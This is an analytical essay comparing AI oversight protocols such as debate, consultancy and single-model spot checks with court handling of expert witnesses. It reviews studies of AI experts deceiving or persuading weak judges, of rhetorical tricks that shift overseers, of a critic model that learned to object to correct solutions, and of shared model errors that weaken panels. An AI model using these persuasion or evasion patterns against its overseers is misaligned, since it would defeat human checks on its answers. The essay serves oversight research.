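| Concurrent evidence | Disagreement resolution | The experts look for the source of their disagreement and may concede |
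| Special master | Delegation to a trusted model | A delegate with more time makes findings for the person in charge |

### Testing the matches

AI debate is fairly similar to a contest between party experts, and even more similar to Boudreau and McCubbins's experiment, because their experts had opposite incentives. The experts' reasons did not help listeners on hard problems, which should worry AI researchers more than most courtroom findings. Real party experts differ from debaters because a lawyer can usually find someone who sincerely believes the answer that helps the client. When researchers assign two debaters to opposite answers, one debater has to defend a false answer.

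Consultancy resembles a trial in which only one side has an expert. The other side's lawyer can usually still prepare a cross-examination, but in consultancy the debate judge has to think of the questions.

A court-appointed expert and an open consultant both choose their own answer. But a court looks for someone with no stake in the case, and the parties can investigate that person's past, as lawyers did with the breast-implant panel. Asking an AI system to explain itself is a poor substitute for that investigation because, as Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) point out in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, its explanation may not describe how it reached its answer. The comparison with a court's expert is weaker still for the protocol as Fabien Roger's *Open consultancy* (2024) first defined it, because Roger would train the system to be as convincing as possible. A court would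 not regard an expert as neutral if the expert's fee depended on how convincing the testimony was.

Disagreement resolution comes from mediation, not court procedure. The two AI experts have no clients, and the debate judge only reads the transcript afterwards. This is closer to the private meeting where court experts write a joint statement than to the experts being questioned in front of a judge. The two settings also tend to fail in opposite ways. The opinions of party experts in Perillo and colleagues' mock trial stayed far apart, while the AI experts nearly always agreed, often on the wrong answer. When Jiang and colleagues recorded how often each model kept or changed its answer, about 86% of GPT-4o's moves were switches to the other expert's answer, including 36% that went from right to wrong. Evidence that human experts are stubborn therefore has little bearing on these models, and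 the warnings about dominant personalities and false agreement are more relevant.

Delegation to a trusted model is the weakest match. A special master often knows more about the subject than the judge who reviews the findings. A trusted model may know more than the people relying on it, but it usually knows less than the model it checks, so it faces the same problem as a jury. Kenton and colleagues used a smaller model in this way in their 2026 training experiment, and they expect developers could naturally use each generation of models to judge the next. The precedent is still a useful warning because judges rarely rejected masters' findings, and people may review a trusted model's findings just as lightly.

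### Why a consultant is a poor model of a neutral expert

A neutral expert's conclusion is itself evidence. If the expert is right about 80% of similar questions, a person who understands none of the reasons still learns a lot from the answer. A consultant's conclusion is not evidence, because the experimenters assigned it and made it wrong half the time. A debate judge also can learn only from the arguments.

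Consultancy therefore usefully tests whether people can resist one-sided persuasion, but it cannot show how well they would do with an honest adviser. In *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) argue that it is also too easy to beat. When debate does better than consultancy, that may show only that hearing both sides is better than hearing only one, which is wrong half the time.

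Consultancy can also make an expert's mistakes look easier to catch than they are. In 2024 experiments, Kenton and colleagues found that judges were about equally accurate with assigned and open consultants when the consultant argued for the right answer, but less accurate with the open consultant when it argued for the wrong one. The researchers suspect this is because an open consultant makes its mistakes on harder questions, while an assigned consultant also has to argue for wrong answers to easy ones. A neutral expert's mistakes would probably also fall on hard questions, where a layperson is least able to notice them.

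### How deference affects accuracy

Suppose a debate judge follows a neutral expert 90% of the time. In the other 10% of cases, the debate judge decides alone and is right 60% of the time. If the expert is right 80% of the time, overall accuracy is

0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.78, or 78%.

If the expert is right only half the time, it is

0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.51, or 51%.

The debate judge behaves identically in both cases, but accuracy falls by 27 percentage points because the expert is less reliable. When the judge defers to the expert, the result depends almost entirely on the expert.

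The calculation assumes that the debate judge is as likely to follow the expert when the expert is wrong as when the expert is right, and that the debate judge's 60% accuracy when deciding alone does not depend on which cases those are. Out of 100 questions, the better expert gets 20 wrong. The debate judge decides two of those alone and corrects about one. Of the 80 questions the expert gets right, the debate judge decides eight alone and gets about three wrong, so overall accuracy is slightly below the expert's 80%.

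A discerning debate judge would follow the better expert more often when that expert was right, which would break the independence assumption. A debate judge who followed the expert in 95% of the cases where the expert was right, and 70% where the expert was wrong, would still follow the expert 90% of the time overall. If the judge's decisions in the other 10% of cases were still right 60% of the time, overall accuracy would rise from 78% to 82%. Studies of court-appointed experts often report only the rate of agreement, which cannot distinguish the more accurate judge from the less accurate one.

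Deference does further harm if developers use the decisions to train the AI. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues describe a protocol, OpenTrust, in which the AI chooses an answer and the debate judge always believes it. This would score well with current models, which usually choose the right answer, but it provides no oversight. The researchers propose measuring how much more an AI gains by arguing for the truth than for a falsehood. If a debate judge gives a true answer a probability of 0.8 when the AI argues for it, and a false answer 0.6 when the AI argues for that, the measure is the difference between the natural logarithms of the two probabilities, about 0.29. Under OpenTrust both probabilities are 1 and the difference is zero, so training would give the AI no reason to prefer the truth.

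A test of the measure used 100 school mathematics problems, with GPT-4o-mini as the debate judge. Debate gave the truth the greatest advantage. Consultancy did worse than rewarding the AI for agreeing with the debate judge's initial view. It also did worse than having the debate judge read one argument without asking questions, which suggests that the conversation gave the consultant more chances to mislead. The experiment was small and used only one debate judge, so that explanation needs more testing.

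### What changes when the experts are AI systems

Debaters may be copies of one model, as in the experiment by Carro and colleagues. This makes the contest more even than many trials, where one side can afford a much better expert. But copies are likely to share false beliefs, and neither will expose a mistake that both make. Using different models helps only partly. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models tend to make the same mistakes, especially if they are accurate or come from the same developer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable, and that AI judges give higher scores to models like themselves.

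Shared errors also weaken panels. If three judges each make mistakes independently on 10% of questions, a majority vote is wrong only 2.8% of the time, but this rises to 10% if they all make the same mistakes. In *SLMJury* (2026), the best panel of three AI judges was right 89.61% of the time and the best single judge 89.55%, because the strongest judges shared most of their mistakes. Shared errors are a serious problem for AI oversight, and the problem may get worse as models improve. The three vaccine masters had a similar weakness, but scientists outside the programme could check their conclusions with new studies.

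AI debaters' incentives come from training, which could help or hurt. Developers can make one debater's gain equal the other's loss, while an expert hired by one side in court normally gets paid whoever wins. Training can also override bad instructions. When Kenton and colleagues prompted their model to behave in a misaligned way, training still made its answers more accurate, and debate training did so more than the usual method. But training rewards whatever the debate judge approves, and their critic learned to object to correct solutions. Expert witnesses can also learn what impresses juries, but they get far less practice than a model does in training.

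An AI debater has no career to lose and cannot go to prison for perjury. The lack of these deterrents is a disadvantage for AI oversight, but it is unclear how large. Small penalties for lying worked well in Boudreau and McCubbins's experiment, but courts can seldom prove that an expert's opinion was a lie. Career incentives can also encourage partisanship, since experts who please lawyers get more work. Developers could penalise false statements during training, but only those they can identify.

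AI debate also removes some of the selection that Gross considered the main problem with party experts, because nobody has to consult 20 specialists to find one who will defend a given answer. But selection could return if each debater wrote 20 arguments and submitted the most persuasive.

The main advantage AI oversight has over courts is that researchers can repeat a debate and score it. They can swap the debaters' sides, change who speaks first, show the same exchange to hundreds of people and use questions with known answers. This lets them measure how often people follow an expert who is right and how often they follow one who is wrong, which courts can almost never do. If a protocol does badly, researchers can change it before anyone relies on it.

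Those scores come from questions with known answers and may not carry over to the questions that matter most. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues warn that a protocol might work only in subjects where researchers can establish the answers. Most experiments also tell a cooperative model to argue for something false, and a model that was really trying to deceive people might do it differently. Courts are still in a worse position, because they have neither kind of test.

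### Opponents or colleagues when an expert may be dishonest

If one of two AI experts may be trying to mislead its overseer, making them opponents gives the other a reason to expose any lie. In a reply to Roger, Khan says he can produce a plausible argument that the square root of 3 is rational and another that it is irrational, and a non-expert who reads only one may accept it. In a debate, the non-expert sees both arguments side by side, and the honest debater can point to the false step. Elasky and colleagues noticed a related pattern in AI debate judges' mistakes. Judges that heard only one side tended to accept a plausible-looking story.

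Roger thinks a single AI can be enough if developers train it to be convincing and let it choose its answer. This depends on whether the truth is the most convincing answer it can give. In a comment on Kenton and colleagues' 2024 experiments, he noted that they had not tested this, since doing so would probably require training the consultant (the single AI). If people find some false answer more convincing than the truth, his method would teach the AI to give it. Debate training has the same weakness, but it also rewards a second AI for explaining what is wrong with the answer.

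English judges in the Manchester pilot also kept traditional cross-examination for serious attacks on an expert's credibility. But mock-jury experiments suggest that setting experts against each other may make people doubt all of them instead of identifying the unreliable one. An AI overseer with the same doubts could stay fairly safe by rejecting any answer that remains in dispute. However, it would then reject many correct answers, and a dishonest debater could deliberately block useful work.

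Jiang and colleagues prove that if the judge is weak enough, letting the experts cooperate to resolve their disagreement is at least as accurate as debate. Their proof requires the experts' confidence to be a reasonable guide to whether they are right, and a deceptive expert could easily make it misleading.

Cooperation could still help against a liar. An opponent that wins by objecting will object to everything, so the overseer learns little from its objections. When an honest expert is free to concede but refuses, that is a useful warning. Narrowing the dispute to one step also leaves the liar less room to be vague. Court experience supports this last point. In *ASIC v Cassimatis*, the experts turned out to be answering different questions, and Mazur's exchange of letters made untestable claims about power lines testable.

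Courts have also seen cooperation between experts fail. A quieter expert may give way to a more confident one, much as GPT-4o readily switches answers. Three neurosurgeons may agree on a standard that protects their profession, and the errors that models share pose a similar problem. An overseer should therefore not treat agreement between two similar models as strong evidence.

A hybrid session, in which experts first identify where they disagree and lawyers then cross-examine them, suggests a better design. Two different models could find the step they dispute without agreeing on an answer, and then debate that step. A third could earn a reward for finding mistakes in what the first two accepted. This would address the false-agreement problem more directly than debate or disagreement resolution, but it would need its own tests, including some with a model trained to deceive.

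### The biases of human overseers

People who oversee AI will often know or guess the AI's answer before they start checking. Recchia and colleagues call the effect of this knowledge "implicit consultancy". For example, an evaluator deciding whether a powerful model is safe already knows that the model's answer will probably be yes, and may believe that answer because the model has been right about so much else.

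Their first study shows how strongly an AI's answer can influence people. On average, participants gave the model's answer a probability of 53% before talking to it and 81% afterwards. The participants' own answers were right 71% of the time, significantly below the 75% they would have scored by always accepting the model's answer. Participants who had first read arguments for both answers scored 73%, and the others scored 69%.

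The researchers examined 72 conversations in which a participant answered correctly although the model's original answer had been wrong. In 40 of them, the participant had drawn out contradictions, combined information from different questions, or both, much as a successful cross-examiner would. But in another 20, the model had given the right answer during the conversation. The researchers warn that a competent deceiver might avoid contradicting itself.

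More time and money did not solve the problem. For the second study, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions about law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. For each question, they recorded their own view, saw the AI's answer, and then researched online for about 20 minutes. They were paid $17.50 a question. The half who also received the AI's suggestions about what to research were right 73% of the time, and the others 74%. Participants still grew more confident in the AI's wrong answers, apparently because they gave too much weight to anything that supported those answers.

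Ten other people did the same research without seeing the AI's answer. They also averaged 73%, but two scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106. Ten people are too few for a firm conclusion, but the result suggests that seeing the AI's answer may hold back the best researchers. One possible remedy, modelled on Robertson's blind experts, is to have some overseers investigate a question without learning which answer the AI favours, and then have others compare those overseers' conclusions with the AI's answer.

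Style can also influence overseers. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people each read a debate about who had committed the crime in a detective story. In most of the debates, the researchers had rewritten one side's arguments to use a trick: fixing the reader's attention on an early claim, reasoning fallaciously, or adding jargon or length. The rewritten side accused the culprit in some debates and an innocent suspect in others. The tricks moved verdicts towards the rewritten side by 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2), but the study was too small to show which tricks worked.

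Debate might resist these tricks better than the result suggests. Liu and colleagues left the opponent's speeches unchanged, so the opponent could not point out a fallacy or explain the jargon. They also kept only rewritten debates that had shifted at least one of six AI models towards the rewritten side and none away from it, which probably favoured effective tricks. Still, the people were choosing between two suspects on evidence they could understand. Jargon might influence them more in a technical dispute, where they would understand less of the evidence. Training could also teach an AI such tricks without anyone intending it, whereas lawyers have to look for experts with an impressive manner.

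### Checking a single model's claims

Overseeing AI often involves only one AI, with no opponent to challenge its claims. Zhang and colleagues set out conditions under which a person can safely accept a single model's claim by checking parts of it. In their example, an AI has written a conference schedule and claims it has no conflicts. The organiser lists every requirement, such as no speaker having two sessions at once, then repeatedly picks one at random, checks it against fixed records, and rejects the schedule if any check fails.

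The method requires three numbers for each check:

- *q*, the highest chance that a false claim passes a correctly performed check.
- *c*, the lowest chance that the person performs the check correctly.
- *a*, the lowest chance that an honest AI supplies what the person needs for the check.

A false claim then has at most a 1 − *c*(1 − *q*) chance of passing each check. Multiplying these limits gives an upper limit on its chance of passing every check, and the person accepts the claim only when that overall limit falls below a chosen level. This protection holds however the AI answers, honestly or not, but accepting true claims requires a cooperative AI. The guaranteed chance of accepting a true claim is the product of *a* × *c* over all the checks, so it shrinks with each additional check.

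The conditions are hard to meet. Suppose a schedule must meet 100 requirements and breaks one of them, so *q* is 0.99, and the organiser performs 90% of checks correctly. A false claim could then pass each check with a probability of 0.991, and it would take 332 passed checks, more than three times the number of requirements, to bring the risk of accepting it below 5%. The organiser would almost certainly make a mistake in that many checks, so the method would give almost no guarantee of accepting a correct schedule. Even an organiser who made only one mistake in 1,000 checks would need 299 passed checks, and would have only a 74% chance of doing them all without a mistake.

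The method works much better when each check is likely to expose an error. To test a claimed product of two large matrices (grids of numbers), a person can multiply both sides of the equation by a random column of zeros and ones, which is far less work than repeating the multiplication. A wrong product fails this test at least half the time. Zhang and colleagues calculate that five such tests would limit the risk of accepting a wrong product to 3.3%, compared with 6.2% if the person did the full multiplication with the same total effort. Both figures assume rates of human error that the researchers have not measured.

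The researchers did run simulations in which one AI model questioned another, without the formal checks. On graduate-level science questions, the questioner rejected 94% of deliberately wrong answers. It still rejected 91% when the other model was told that the questioner was smaller and was instructed to keep up a convincing defence. When the same pair faced a harder set of questions, with no instruction to deceive, the questioner accepted 32% of the wrong initial answers unchanged but only 25% of the right ones. A questioner that cannot check the subject matter may accept answers that merely sound right.

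Cross-examination usually has no equivalent of *q*. A lawyer can ask an expert 100 questions without knowing how likely any of them is to expose a mistake. Courts could sometimes do better by checking a random sample of an expert's work. In the asbestos litigation, a judge could have picked some of the radiologist's 1,807 diagnoses at random and asked independent specialists to repeat them. If a fifth of the diagnoses were wrong, a sample of 14 would include at least one wrong diagnosis about 96% of the time. But *Wells* depended on a single question of cause, so there was no such list to sample from. Many of the questions people most want to ask a powerful AI will be more like the one in *Wells*.
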